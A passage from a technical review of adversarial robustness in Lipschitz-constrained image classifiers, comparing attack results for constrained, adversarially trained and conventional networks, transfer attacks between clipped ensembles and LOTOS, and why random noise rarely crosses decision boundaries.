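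### More iterations against a guaranteed bound

Qian and Wegman built networks whose layers never increase the L2 distance between two inputs. For a weight matrix W, they sum the absolute values in each row of WᵀW and take the largest sum, then do the same for WWᵀ. The smaller of the two results, b, is at least the square of W's spectral norm, so dividing W by √b guarantees a norm of at most 1. For a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), √b is about 1.73 and the true norm is about 1.62, so the rescaled matrix has a norm of about 0.93. The method can make a layer less sensitive than the bound allows, but it never lets a layer exceed the bound, as power iteration can when it stops early.

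Other parts of the design keep the margin from shrinking. The networks replace ReLU with both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), which preserves negative values, and a term in the loss function rewards larger margins. A separate 1-Lipschitz function computes each class's score, so a perturbation can move two scores in opposite directions, each by the perturbation's full length. The certified radius is therefore half the margin.

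Qian and Wegman ran the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack on these networks with varying numbers of iterations. They ran the same attack on conventional networks and on adversarially trained networks from Madry and colleagues. The L2 limit was 3 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in percent, and a dash means Qian and Wegman give no figure.

| Attack iterations | MNIST, conventional | MNIST, adversarial training | MNIST, constrained | CIFAR-10, conventional | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, constrained |
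|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.1 | 98.5 | 98.7 | 95.0 | 87.1 | 79.2 |
| 100 | 70.2 | 91.7 | 77.6 | 0 | 13.9 | 10.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 51.5 | 20.3 | 0 | 9.4 | 10.1 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 0 | 9.0 | 10.1 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 9.8 | 20.1 | 0 | – | 10.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 7.6 | 20.1 | – | – | – |

On MNIST, the ranking of the two defended networks depends on how long the attack runs. After 1,000 iterations, the adversarially trained network appeared more than twice as accurate as the constrained one, but after a million it had lost most of that accuracy. In one case, the perturbation the attack found to make the adversarially trained network classify a 0 as a 5 had length 4.4 after 1,000 iterations and 2.1 after 10,000. The constrained network's accuracy also fell sharply, from 77.6% to 20.3%, before it stopped changing.

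Qian and Wegman attribute this stability to the certificate, but certifying a perturbation of length 3 requires a margin of 6. Their MNIST network had an average margin of 2.8, which certifies a radius of only 1.4, so for a typical image the attack was outside the guaranteed distance. The constant accuracy shows that further searching did not help the attacker, although an attack that always gets stuck in the same place would produce the same pattern. That explanation is less likely because ten separate runs of 1,000 iterations on CIFAR-10 again left 10.1% accuracy. A query attack would have tested this possibility better, since it does not rely on gradients.

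Under attack, the constrained network clearly outperformed the conventional network on both datasets, as the conventional network's accuracy fell to zero. On CIFAR-10, however, the constrained network classified only a tenth of the images correctly under attack, and the constraint reduced its clean accuracy by almost 16 points. It outperformed the adversarially trained network by between one and two points. That comparison also favours the constrained network, because Madry and colleagues had trained the other network against L∞ perturbations, while Qian and Wegman attacked it with L2 perturbations. Qian and Wegman used the L∞-trained network because an earlier study had found that training against L2 attacks gave weaker L2 robustness.

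When Qian and Wegman added adversarial training to their networks, accuracy under long attacks rose to 24.4% on MNIST and 20.4% on CIFAR-10, and stayed the same from 1,000 iterations onwards.

They also removed parts of the MNIST design one at a time and attacked each version for 1,000 iterations. Without control of the weights, the average margin rose from 2.8 to 68.3, but accuracy under attack fell from 20.3% to zero. Accuracy fell to 8.9% without the loss term that rewards margins, to 9.9% with ordinary pooling layers in place of the special ones, and to 15.1% with only one side of the ReLU. At this attack size, the Lipschitz bound was necessary for any robustness, but removing either the loss term or the special pooling also cut accuracy by more than half.

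Finlay and colleagues later claimed to beat the 10.1% on CIFAR-10 by over 11 points without adversarial training. Their figure comes from the ResNeXt-34 with both the penalty and the tanh layer; with the penalty alone, accuracy at the same distance was zero. They considered their PGD attack stronger than the Carlini–Wagner attack, but they judged the latter by its default settings. Qian and Wegman had run Carlini–Wagner for up to 100,000 iterations on CIFAR-10, so the claimed improvement is doubtful.

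### Equal bounds with unequal accuracy

Two networks can have the same guaranteed bound and almost the same certified accuracy, yet perform very differently under attack. In *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021) built networks from convex potential layers and compared them with SOC networks, which use skew orthogonal convolutions. Convex potential layers, described earlier, are residual blocks that subtract a scaled Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b) from their input, using the largest step size that keeps the block 1-Lipschitz.

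On CIFAR-10, the smallest convex potential network had a clean accuracy of 75.6% and a certified accuracy of 62.3% at an L2 radius of 0.14, compared with 77.6% and 62.0% for a ten-layer SOC network. But under a ten-step PGD attack, the convex potential network was more than 10 points more accurate than the SOC network at a distance of 0.8. On CIFAR-100, it was about 10 points more accurate at a distance of 0.6. The accuracies are averages over three training runs, so one lucky run is unlikely to explain the differences.

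Meunier and colleagues suggest that their convex potential layers often shrink distances, while SOC layers are built to preserve them. The convex potential network's true Lipschitz constant may therefore be well below 1, in which case its certificates underestimate its robustness by more than those of SOC networks do. This fits the sceptics' argument that the bound alone is a poor predictor of measured robustness.

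Meunier and colleagues used only ten PGD steps and included no query attack to check whether the gradients were equally useful on both networks. In Qian and Wegman's CIFAR-10 experiment, the constrained network's accuracy had settled by 100 iterations. This suggests that attacks of moderate length are adequate, but it does not show that ten steps are enough. The experiment also included no conventional network, so it compares constrained designs only with one another and cannot measure the benefit of the constraint.

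### Square Attack on 1-Lipschitz networks

Gai, Wang and Zhang (2024) reported query-attack results in *OTAD* for two networks with guaranteed Lipschitz bounds, which they compared with their own defence. SOC+, an improved SOC network, is 1-Lipschitz in L2. The ℓ∞-distance net uses neurons that compute L∞ distances, so its bound is in L∞. On 1,000 random MNIST test images, they ran PGD with 100 steps and Square Attack with 2,000 queries, both with L2-bounded perturbations.

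The experiments included no undefended network, but they did include an ordinary ResNet behind a median filter, which smooths an image by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. This ResNet would probably have been no more robust without the filter. The adversarial training used L∞ perturbations of at most 0.1. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| MNIST model | Clean | PGD, L2 2 | Square Attack, L2 2 | PGD, L2 3 | Square Attack, L2 3 |
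|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC+ | 96.0 | 95.2 | 56.4 | 94.9 | 26.1 |
| ℓ∞-distance net | 98.5 | 78.4 | 14.0 | 71.5 | 16.3 |
| OTAD | 96.3 | 95.2 | 63.0 | 94.7 | 41.6 |
| Adversarial training | 98.6 | 12.3 | 25.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Ordinary ResNet with median filter | 97.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The PGD figures for SOC+ greatly overstate its robustness. They show almost no loss of accuracy even at a distance of 3, but Square Attack caused far more errors without using gradients. The same happened with the other two Lipschitz-based models. On the adversarially trained network, PGD was the stronger attack, as expected.

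Even the lower figures may be too high, because the ℓ∞-distance net's accuracy under Square Attack rose slightly at the larger limit. The random search could have produced this small rise by chance, but a converged search would not have produced it.

The number of queries also affected accuracy. In another experiment with OTAD on MNIST, Gai and colleagues measured 56.3% accuracy after 500 queries at a distance of 3, compared with 41.6% after 2,000. Part of the apparent robustness therefore came from a slow search, and AutoAttack's usual 5,000 queries might reduce accuracy further.

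With these reservations, the MNIST results favour the constrained networks. At a distance of 2, SOC+ kept 56.4% accuracy under Square Attack, while the filtered ResNet fell to 0%. SOC+ also did better than the adversarially trained network, though that network had been trained against a different norm from the one used in the attack.

Gai and colleagues ran a second query attack with Nevergrad, a general-purpose optimisation library that needs no gradients, using a budget of 850 and random mutations of size 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. SOC+ kept 75.2%, 51.6% and 23.9% accuracy, and the ℓ∞-distance net kept 80.0%, 69.8% and 60.4%. The filtered ResNet, the nearest thing to a conventional baseline, kept at most 1.2%. Both constrained networks again beat this baseline, but the ℓ∞-distance net now did better than SOC+, which had been well ahead under Square Attack. The mutation size is a search setting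 and does not limit the final perturbation, so one cannot match these accuracies to the L2 distances in the table.

On CIFAR-10, Gai and colleagues used AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack but gives only the combined accuracy. The table shows results at an L2 distance of 0.5, and both adversarially trained networks were trained at that same distance. TRADES with AWP is a stronger form of adversarial training that also perturbs the network's weights.

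| CIFAR-10 model | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC+ | 77.8 | 45.9 | 41.8 |
| ℓ∞-distance net | 56.1 | 20.3 | 1.0 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 89.7 | 66.3 | 63.0 |
| ResNet-18, TRADES with AWP | 89.4 | 74.1 | 71.7 |

PGD and AutoAttack nearly agree on SOC+, unlike the two attacks on MNIST. Meunier and colleagues list a similar 20-layer SOC+ network with 76.3% clean accuracy and 36.0% certified accuracy at a distance of 0.42. If certified accuracy keeps falling at the same rate, it would be about 29% at 0.5, so the worst-case accuracy of such a network at that distance probably lies between 29% and 42%. This range assumes that the certificates are sound, but Béthune and colleagues measured Lipschitz constants above 1 in skew orthogonal layers.

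This experiment also omits an undefended classifier. Finlay and colleagues found that a conventional ResNeXt-34 lost over half its accuracy at a distance of 0.1, so it would probably have very little left at 0.5. SOC+ is almost certainly more robust than that model. But ordinary adversarial training was more accurate than SOC+, by about 12 points on clean images and 21 under AutoAttack.

The norm used in adversarial training also mattered. A ResNet-18 trained against L∞ perturbations reached 57.9% accuracy under the same L2 AutoAttack, five points lower than the version trained against L2 perturbations. Qian and Wegman had relied on an earlier result in which L∞ training did better. Their comparison may therefore have understated how robust adversarial training can make a model, though they tested it with perturbations three times as large.

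The ℓ∞-distance net's robustness depended on the attack. It kept 20.3% accuracy under PGD and 1.0% under AutoAttack. Its guaranteed Lipschitz bound covers L∞ perturbations and did not produce useful robustness to these L2 attacks.

### OTAD and its neighbour search

Gai and colleagues designed OTAD to avoid the accuracy lost when Lipschitz constraints are imposed during training. They first train an ordinary residual network with weight decay and store the features it computes for every training image. To classify a new image, OTAD finds the ten most similar training images. It then solves an optimisation problem to find features for the new image that fit smoothly with those neighbours' stored features, within a chosen limit on the slope.

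This gives a local bound and a weaker guarantee than SOC+. If no solution satisfies the limit, the program raises the limit and tries again. A small change to the image can also replace one neighbour with another, which changes the problem the program solves and may make the output jump.

Some steps in OTAD have no usable gradient, so Gai and colleagues ran the PGD attack on it using gradients from the original residual network. This resembles a transfer attack with the undefended network as the surrogate, except that the attacker also sees OTAD's outputs during the search. On MNIST, at a distance of 2, OTAD's accuracy was 95.2% under this attack and 63.0% under Square Attack. The original network's gradients were evidently a poor guide to OTAD's weaknesses, and an evaluation that relied on them alone would have overstated its robustness.

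For CIFAR-10, Gai and colleagues replaced the residual network with a transformer and added a small second network to choose the neighbours. Clean accuracy was 91.2%, and accuracy under PGD at a distance of 0.5 was 86.1%. When they attacked the second network instead, accuracy fell to 9.5%. In a version that used a single attention block to find neighbours, this attack reduced accuracy only from 60.6% to 49.6%, but clean accuracy was 30 points lower than in the first version. They note that the attack is difficult when the neighbour-finding network is unknown, but that protection depends on secrecy, and a Lipschitz bound does not.

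A faster version of OTAD replaces the optimisation step with a network trained to imitate it, which also allows AutoAttack to compute gradients. This version kept 76.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at a distance of 0.5, more than any adversarially trained network tested. A similar version for ImageNet kept 63.6% at a distance of 2, with 78.8% clean accuracy. Neither test included an attack aimed at the neighbour search, so both results may greatly overstate worst-case robustness.

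Gai and colleagues also trained the imitating network to reproduce the original transformer's features instead of the smooth solution. This version kept 65.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, only 10.5 points less. They conclude that the robustness comes primarily from the smoothing, but if it did, this version should have lost most of its accuracy. Accuracy fell to 9.5% under the targeted attack, so a likely explanation is that AutoAttack failed to exploit the neighbour search.

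## Whether attacks transfer more easily between Lipschitz-constrained models

*Training Robust Ensembles Requires Rethinking Lipschitz Continuity* (Ebrahimpour Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on transfer attacks. Tightening the Lipschitz control on a group of networks made each network better at withstanding attacks on itself, but attacks that succeeded on one network were more likely to fool the others.

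The result comes from research on ensembles, which are groups of networks that classify each image together. An ensemble helps against attacks only if its members make different mistakes, so it gives little protection if attacks transfer easily between them. The result also matters for a single constrained network, because an attacker can train a constrained surrogate.

### Transfer between clipped networks

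Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 in groups of three. They used FastClip to hold the spectral norm of every convolutional and dense layer close to a chosen value, C. In the main version, they removed batch normalisation because it can undo the clipping. For each ordered pair of networks in a group, they attacked the first with 50 steps of PGD at an L∞ limit of 0.04 (about 10/255) and measured the transfer rate to the second. They averaged the rates across the six pairs and repeated the experiment with three groups trained from different random seeds.

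As C fell, the networks' average robust accuracy and the average transfer rate between them both rose. Networks with batch normalisation followed the same pattern, although clipping is only approximate for them. Graphs show these results, and the tables cover a related test with separate surrogates.

C is the norm of one layer, and the network's Lipschitz constant can be much larger. Each of ResNet-18's eight residual blocks adds its input to the output of two convolutions. With C = 1, the usual rule gives a bound of 2 for each block and 2⁸, or 256, for the whole network. These networks are therefore constrained much more loosely than the 1-Lipschitz networks described earlier.

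### A bound on the difference in loss

To explain the result, Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues offer a proposition about two models, F and G, whose losses both have a Lipschitz constant of at most L. If R is a model's average loss and an attack on F adds a perturbation δ of length at most ε to each image, then

|R_F(x + δ) − R_G(x + δ)| ≤ 2Lε + |R_F(x) − R_G(x)|.

In the proof, the perturbation can change each model's loss by at most Lε, so the gap between the two losses can grow by at most 2Lε. According to the paper, a smaller L makes the models behave more alike on the same adversarial images, which "might imply" a higher transfer rate.

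The inequality is correct, but it is no more evidence of transfer than of resistance. Two models have similar losses whether the attack fools both or neither. A small Lε suggests that it fools neither. If the clean losses are 0.2 and 0.3 and Lε is 0.05, the attacked losses cannot exceed 0.25 and 0.35, so the attack has little effect on either model.

Average losses also don't show which images a model gets wrong. If an attack fools F on ten images out of 100 and G on ten different ones, the two models can have the same average loss even though the transfer rate between them is zero.

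The proposition gives no useful limit for the networks in the experiment. A Lipschitz bound of 256 on the scores allows a Lipschitz constant of about 362 for the cross-entropy loss, and an L∞ perturbation of 0.04 can have an L2 length of 2.2. The proposition then allows the gap to grow by about 1,600, whereas a classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.3. The true constants may be far smaller, but nobody has measured them for these networks. The claim that clipping raises transfer therefore depends on the experiment.

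Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues also suggest that clipping reduces the number of possible solutions in training, so separately trained networks end up more alike. This is plausible, and their experiments with surrogate models give it some support.

### Conventional and clipped surrogates

In these experiments, the attacker trains a separate surrogate model and uses it to attack an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks without batch normalisation. Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues report "robust accuracy" for their transfer attacks, which they define as 100% minus the transfer rate, so it excludes images on which the attack failed against the surrogate. The table converts their figures back to transfer rates, in percent.

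| Surrogate | Conventional target | Target clipped at C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 80.7 | 61.0 |
| Clipped at 1.5 | 86.9 | 80.2 |
| Clipped at 1.2 | 86.8 | 84.1 |
| Clipped at 1.0 | 86.4 | 86.1 |
| Clipped at 0.8 | 84.3 | 87.1 |

Attacks made on a conventional surrogate transfer to the clipped target at a rate almost 20 points lower than to the conventional target. The difference disappears when the surrogate is clipped at the same value as the target. When the surrogate is clipped more tightly, at 0.8, the clipped target is slightly more vulnerable than the conventional one. The reported variation between runs is at most 1.3 points, too small to explain the change from 61.0% to 86.1%.

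Attacks fool a clipped surrogate on fewer images, however, so a higher transfer rate does not necessarily mean more successful attacks. Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues tabulate white-box results only for ensembles. PGD left conventional ensembles with 21.5% accuracy and clipped ones with 37.4%, which suggests surrogate failure rates of roughly 78.5% and 62.6%. Multiplying these by the transfer rates gives a rough estimate of the share of images on which each attack would fool both the surrogate and the target.

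| Surrogate | Conventional target | Target clipped at C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 63% | 48% |
| Clipped at 1.0 | 54% | 54% |

On these estimates, an attacker would do best with a surrogate of the same type as the target. The clipped target would still be safer than the conventional one against such an attacker, but its advantage would shrink from 15 points to 9. The 9-point figure is approximate because the calculation uses ensembles in place of single surrogates and leaves out perturbations that fail on the surrogate but fool the target.

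The images on which a clipped surrogate fails may also be easier to attack, which would help explain why attacks from clipped surrogates transfer better to conventional targets too. But switching from a conventional surrogate to one clipped at 1.0 cut the share of images that survived by less than a third on the conventional target, from 19.3% to 13.6%, and by almost two thirds on the clipped target, from 39.0% to 13.9%. This is probably because clipped networks share weaknesses, although the same pattern would appear if some images were unusually easy to attack only on clipped networks.

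Some other results suggest that the attacks were weaker than their stated limits imply. The conventional ensemble kept 18.9% accuracy under white-box AutoAttack, whereas the conventional networks that Finlay and colleagues tested kept at most 1.1% under PGD at the smaller limit of 8/255. This may be because the limit applied to rescaled colour values. The results for other norms are harder to explain. An L1 limit of 0.04 allows colour changes totalling only about ten steps on the 0–255 scale across an image, yet transfer rates were around 80%. Comparisons within the study are more reliable than the absolute numbers.

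### LOTOS

Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues designed LOTOS (Layer-wise Orthogonalization for Training Robust Ensembles) to make clipped networks less alike. Each layer stretches one direction in its input more than any other. LOTOS trains the networks together and penalises a layer if it also strongly stretches the direction that the corresponding layer of another network stretches most.

For two corresponding layers with matrices A and B, let a and b be the directions they stretch most, each of length 1. The penalty is

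max(0, ‖Ab‖₂ − m) + max(0, ‖Ba‖₂ − m),

where m is the response that LOTOS allows, usually 0.8. Suppose A multiplies the first of two numbers by 1 and the second by 0.3. If B is identical, each layer responds to the other's favoured direction with a length of 1, and the penalty is 0.4. If B does the reverse, each response is 0.3 and there is no penalty. Both layers have a norm of 1 in either case, so the networks can differ without giving up the bound.

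Comparing 15 of the most stretched directions in each layer lowered the transfer rate by less than one point relative to comparing only one, although in principle LOTOS should compare several. Applying the penalty to the first layer alone worked almost as well as applying it to every convolutional layer. Penalizing only the first layer lets LOTOS combine networks with different architectures, since their first layers all receive the same image.

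In another test, Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues replaced the most stretched directions with random ones, and the transfer rate stayed close to that of ordinary clipped networks. This is good evidence that clipped networks are vulnerable to the same attacks partly because their layers are sensitive to the same directions.

The next table gives transfer rates in percent from separately trained surrogates to ensembles, averaged over conventional and clipped surrogates. Lower rates are better for the defender. DLA is another convolutional architecture.

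| Ensemble | Conventional | Clipped at 1 | Clipped with LOTOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, three ResNet-18 | 69.7 | 64.8 | 63.7 |
| CIFAR-10, three DLA | 73.3 | 67.2 | 65.5 |
| CIFAR-100, three ResNet-18 | 84.8 | 81.1 | 79.8 |
| CIFAR-100, three DLA | 83.5 | 80.6 | 79.0 |
| CIFAR-10, three ResNet-18, no batch normalisation | 83.6 | 73.6 | 67.8 |
| CIFAR-10, nine ResNet-18, no batch normalisation | 83.0 | 72.5 | 54.9 |

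The headline gain of 6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 is the difference between the conventional ensemble and LOTOS in the first row. Clipping alone provides 4.9 of those points, and LOTOS adds 1.1, about as much as the results vary between runs. Clean accuracy falls slightly, from 95.3% to 94.6%. LOTOS makes a clearer difference without batch normalisation, where it lowers the transfer rate by 5.8 points with three ensemble members and 17.6 points with nine.

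Without LOTOS, adding clipped networks to an ensemble hardly lowers the transfer rate, which was 73.8% for a single network and 72.5% for nine. Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues take this as a sign that making each member robust does not make the ensemble robust. But the rate for conventional ensembles also barely fell, from 83.9% to 83.0%, so the lack of improvement is not specific to clipping.

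Clipping does not always reduce transfer. For ensembles of three ResNet-50 networks, it raised the transfer rate from 73.0% to 76.3%, while LOTOS lowered it to 65.2%. Adversarial training had a much larger effect than either method. With it, ResNet-18 ensembles with batch normalisation had a transfer rate of 39.9%, and adding clipping and LOTOS lowered this only to 38.3%.

### LOTOS under noise

Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues also tested ensembles of three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 images altered by twelve kinds of ordinary disturbance, such as noise, blur and weather effects. The table gives the accuracy in percent for seven of these disturbances and the average over all twelve.

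| Disturbance | Conventional | Clipped at 1 | Clipped with LOTOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 36.1 | 56.0 | 61.6 |
| Shot noise | 42.9 | 60.1 | 64.5 |
| Impulse noise | 27.0 | 37.8 | 44.5 |
| Speckle noise | 45.8 | 58.9 | 62.7 |
| Pixelation | 44.3 | 69.0 | 70.8 |
| Frost | 62.5 | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| Fog | 77.5 | 64.9 | 63.3 |
| Average of twelve | 58.0 | 65.9 | 67.9 |

On the four kinds of random noise, clipping raised accuracy by about 15 points on average, and LOTOS added another 5. Clipping helped against noise even though it made the members' weaknesses more similar. On fog, however, clipping lowered accuracy by 12.6 points. Fog reduces contrast, and a network that responds weakly to small differences may be worse at telling faded objects apart. The paper does not report how much these results varied between runs.

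### Smoother surrogates

Other groups studied how the surrogate affects transfer, without constraining the target. Wang and Farnia (2023), in *On the Role of Generalization in Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, limited the spectral norm of each layer in their surrogates and attacked conventionally trained networks. They trained the surrogates and targets on separate halves of the data and measured the target's error rate on all images it had classified correctly before the attack. This measure includes images on which the attack failed against the surrogate, so images that are easier to attack cannot inflate it as they can a transfer rate.

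In L2 PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, limiting the spectral norms of an AlexNet surrogate raised the error rate of a VGG-16 target from 10.5% to 16.2%, and that of a ResNet-18 target from 8.7% to 13.9%. On photographs of house numbers, limiting an Inception surrogate's spectral norms raised its success rate against VGG-16 from 19.3% to 33.9%. The gains on CIFAR-100 were proportionally smaller, but the regularised surrogate did better in every L2 comparison that Wang and Farnia tabulate.

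Wang and Farnia used adversarial training for all their surrogates, so their experiment measures what spectral control adds to that training. They attribute the improvement in transfer to generalisation, arguing that a surrogate that overfits its training images less produces attacks that work on more models. Stopping training early, which sets no Lipschitz bound, produced similar gains. A lower spectral norm is therefore one way to get a more effective surrogate, but it may not be the direct cause of the improvement.

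*LRS* (Wu, Luo and Wunsch, 2023) found larger effects with Lipschitz-regularised surrogates. It compared a penalty on the size of the loss gradient, a penalty on how quickly the gradient changes, and both together. Each figure below is the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over five conventional target models for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet.

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, L∞ 4/255 | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | ImageNet, L∞ 8/255 |
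|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 38.8 | 64.9 | 27.7 |
| Penalty on gradient size | 58.9 | 91.6 | 64.5 |
| Penalty on gradient change | 64.2 | 93.7 | 67.6 |
| Both penalties | 68.9 | 95.5 | 69.9 |

The penalty on gradient size lowered the estimated local Lipschitz constant of the CIFAR-10 surrogate from 5.53 to 0.79, and that of the ImageNet surrogate from 977 to 58. White-box attacks on the regularised surrogates still succeeded at least 99.7% of the time. Because the attacks fooled the surrogates on almost every image both before and after regularisation, the higher success on the targets must come from more effective perturbations rather than from a change in which images fooled the surrogates.

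Wu and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the surrogate's loss surface. On a jagged surface, an attack can end in a narrow peak that exists only in the surrogate. On a smoother one, the loss stays high around the adversarial image, so a somewhat different model is more likely to misclassify it too. The smoothness that makes a constrained network harder to attack may therefore also make it a good surrogate. These experiments did not test whether such surrogates are especially effective against constrained targets.

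### Smoothness with diverse gradients

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, made ensembles harder to attack by making the members smoother and their gradients less alike, and they proved that attacks transfer poorly between models with both properties. These results seem to contradict the previous conclusion but are compatible with it, because "smooth" has two meanings here and TRS also controls the directions of the gradients.

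A Lipschitz constant limits the slope of a function. Yang and colleagues limit how quickly the slope of the loss changes, using the smallest β for which

‖∇ℓ(x) − ∇ℓ(x′)‖₂ ≤ β · ‖x − x′‖₂ for all x and x′.

The function 1000x has a Lipschitz constant L of 1,000 but β = 0, because its slope never changes. The function sin(100x)/100 has a Lipschitz constant of only 1, but its slope goes from 1 to −1 over a distance of about 0.03, which gives β = 100. Clipping the layers of a ReLU network limits L but not β, since the gradient can jump wherever a neuron switches on or off.

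Models can have different gradients at the original image and still be vulnerable to the same attack. Yang and colleagues point out that two decision boundaries can be arbitrarily close together even when the models' gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere, for example if both boundaries zigzag. An attack that crosses one boundary would then cross the other. A small β rules this out because it keeps each model's gradient almost constant over the length of the perturbation, so models whose gradients differ at the image also respond differently to the rest of the perturbation.

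If the gradients point the same way, the same smoothness works in the attacker's favour. Yang and colleagues also derived a minimum transfer rate for targeted attacks, which try to produce a particular wrong label. It has roughly the form

transfer rate ≥ c − k · √(1 − s),

where s is the lowest cosine similarity between the two models' loss gradients, and c and k are positive numbers that depend on the models and the attack. Greater similarity raises this minimum. Lower β also raises it, by increasing c and reducing k. Their theory therefore allows smoothness to increase transfer between similar models and to reduce it between dissimilar ones. In the surrogate experiments by Wu and colleagues, the penalty on gradient change targets the same kind of smoothness as TRS, but nothing pushes the surrogate's gradients away from the target's.

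Like TRS, LOTOS makes the models respond differently from one another, but it acts on their layers instead of their loss gradients, and the two methods can be combined. Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues measured a transfer rate of 69.2% for TRS ensembles of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 64.1% when they added clipping, and 58.5% when they also added LOTOS. Clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 92.7%. TRS alone was hardly better than conventional ensembles, which had a rate of 69.7%, but the researchers did not tune its default settings, and the attacks came from separate surrogates rather than other members of the ensemble.

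### Surrogates for testing constrained targets

The clipping experiment supports the earlier advice to attack constrained targets from both conventional and constrained surrogates. Attacks from the conventional surrogate transferred at a rate of 61.0%, so testing it alone would have missed the 86.1% rate from the surrogate clipped like the target. Averaging the two rates, as in the ensemble results, gives 73.6% and hides how much an attacker gains by choosing the better surrogate. Each kind of surrogate needs its own reported result, along with the number of images on which it was fooled.

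The surrogate clipped at 0.8 had the highest transfer rate against the target clipped at 1, so matching the target's bound exactly may not be enough. A tester should therefore try surrogates with several bounds.

The size of the effect in other constrained networks is uncertain. Ebrahimpour Boroojeny's thesis, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), repeats the finding, but there seem to be no independent replications. The clipped ResNets had a bound of 256 or more on their scores when C was at least 1. None of these studies measured transfer between networks with a guaranteed Lipschitz constant of 1. The orthogonal layers in those networks stretch every direction equally, so they have no single most sensitive direction to share.

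## Results under random input noise

Random noise can be many times longer than the smallest adversarial perturbation without changing a prediction. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in d dimensions has a length of about σ√d. For a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.1, this is 5.54, about forty times a certified radius of 0.14. Typical noise would fit inside that radius only if σ were below 0.0025, less than one step on the 0–255 colour scale. The margin certificate therefore cannot explain how a constrained network behaves under visible noise.

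### How noise reaches a decision boundary

The part of the noise that lies along any one fixed direction is a single normal draw with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions the image has. At σ = 0.1, noise with a total length of 5.54 typically carries a CIFAR-10 image only about 0.1 towards the decision boundary or away from it. The rest runs parallel to the boundary, which does no harm if the boundary is flat. For an image at distance r from a single flat boundary, the chance of an error is

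Φ(−r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. At σ = 0.1, this gives an error rate of 8% for a distance of 0.14, 0.8% for 0.24 and 0.001% for 0.42. An attacker can cross the nearest of these boundaries with a perturbation of length 0.14, while random noise forty times as long fails to cross it 92% of the time.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a general result about how far an input must move along a random direction, forwards or backwards, before its label changes. For a linear classifier, this distance is about √d times the shortest distance to the decision boundary, where d is the number of input dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072) that lies 0.14 from the boundary, it is about 7.8.

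They also studied an attacker who can choose the worst perturbation, but only within m randomly chosen directions. This attacker needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as long as the distance to the boundary. With 1% of the directions, which is 31 of CIFAR-10's 3,072, the perturbation needs to be only ten times as long as the shortest one, or 1.4 in the example. Noise is harmless mainly because nobody chooses its direction, and even limited control over the direction removes most of the protection.

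A curved boundary can bend towards the image in many directions at once, so noise that runs parallel to a flat boundary might cross a curved one. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side without crossing it. For purely random noise, their theorem requires this ball's radius to be at least 5d times the image's distance from the boundary. In the CIFAR-10 example, the radius must be at least 2,150, although no two valid images are more than 55 apart. The theorem therefore covers only boundaries that are almost flat. Fawzi and colleagues still report very accurate estimates for deep networks, which suggests that real boundaries are flat enough in most directions.

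A Lipschitz-constrained classifier can still have an extremely jagged decision boundary, as did the 1-Lipschitz network that Béthune and colleagues fitted to a Koch snowflake.

### The average margin under noise

The Lipschitz constant does limit how much the margin varies from one draw of noise to the next. Let g be the score of the true class minus the score of one rival, and let ḡ be the average of g over all noisy copies of an image. Since g changes by at most √2 · L per unit of distance, a standard theorem about Gaussian noise gives

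probability that g falls more than t below ḡ ≤ exp(−t² / (4L²σ²)).

The number of dimensions does not appear in this bound. With L = 1, σ = 0.1 and an average margin of 0.6, the chance that a given rival class overtakes the true class is at most 0.012%. If nine rivals each have that average margin, the chance that any of them overtakes it is at most 0.11%. With an average margin of 0.2, which corresponds to a radius of 0.14, the bound for a single rival is 37%, which is too high to be of much use.

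The bound is limited because ḡ, the average margin under noise, can be lower than the margin on the clean image. Noise of length σ√d can reduce this average by as much as √2 · Lσ√d. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.1 and L = 1, the maximum reduction is 7.8, or thirteen times a margin of 0.6.

A simple function shows that a drop this large is possible. Suppose the true class's score falls with distance from the clean image, in every direction, at a rate of L/√2, while the rival's score rises at the same rate. The network then has Lipschitz constant L. With L = 1 and a clean margin of 0.6, its decision boundary is a sphere of radius 0.42 around the image, which matches the certified radius, so the certificate is exact. Yet noise with σ = 0.1 reduces the margin to about −7.2 for almost every noisy copy, and the network misclassifies them. A flat boundary at the same distance would give an error rate of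 0.001%.

The gap is zero if g is linear over the range of the noise, because the noise draws δ and −δ are equally likely and their effects cancel. It is small if g is nearly linear. If the slope of g changes by at most β per unit of distance, the average falls by at most βσ²d/2. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.1, this bound guarantees a drop below 0.3 only if β is below about 0.02. The actual gap may still be small when β is larger, or when no finite β exists, as in a ReLU network, because upward bends in some directions can offset downward bends in others. The gap also shrinks as σ falls.

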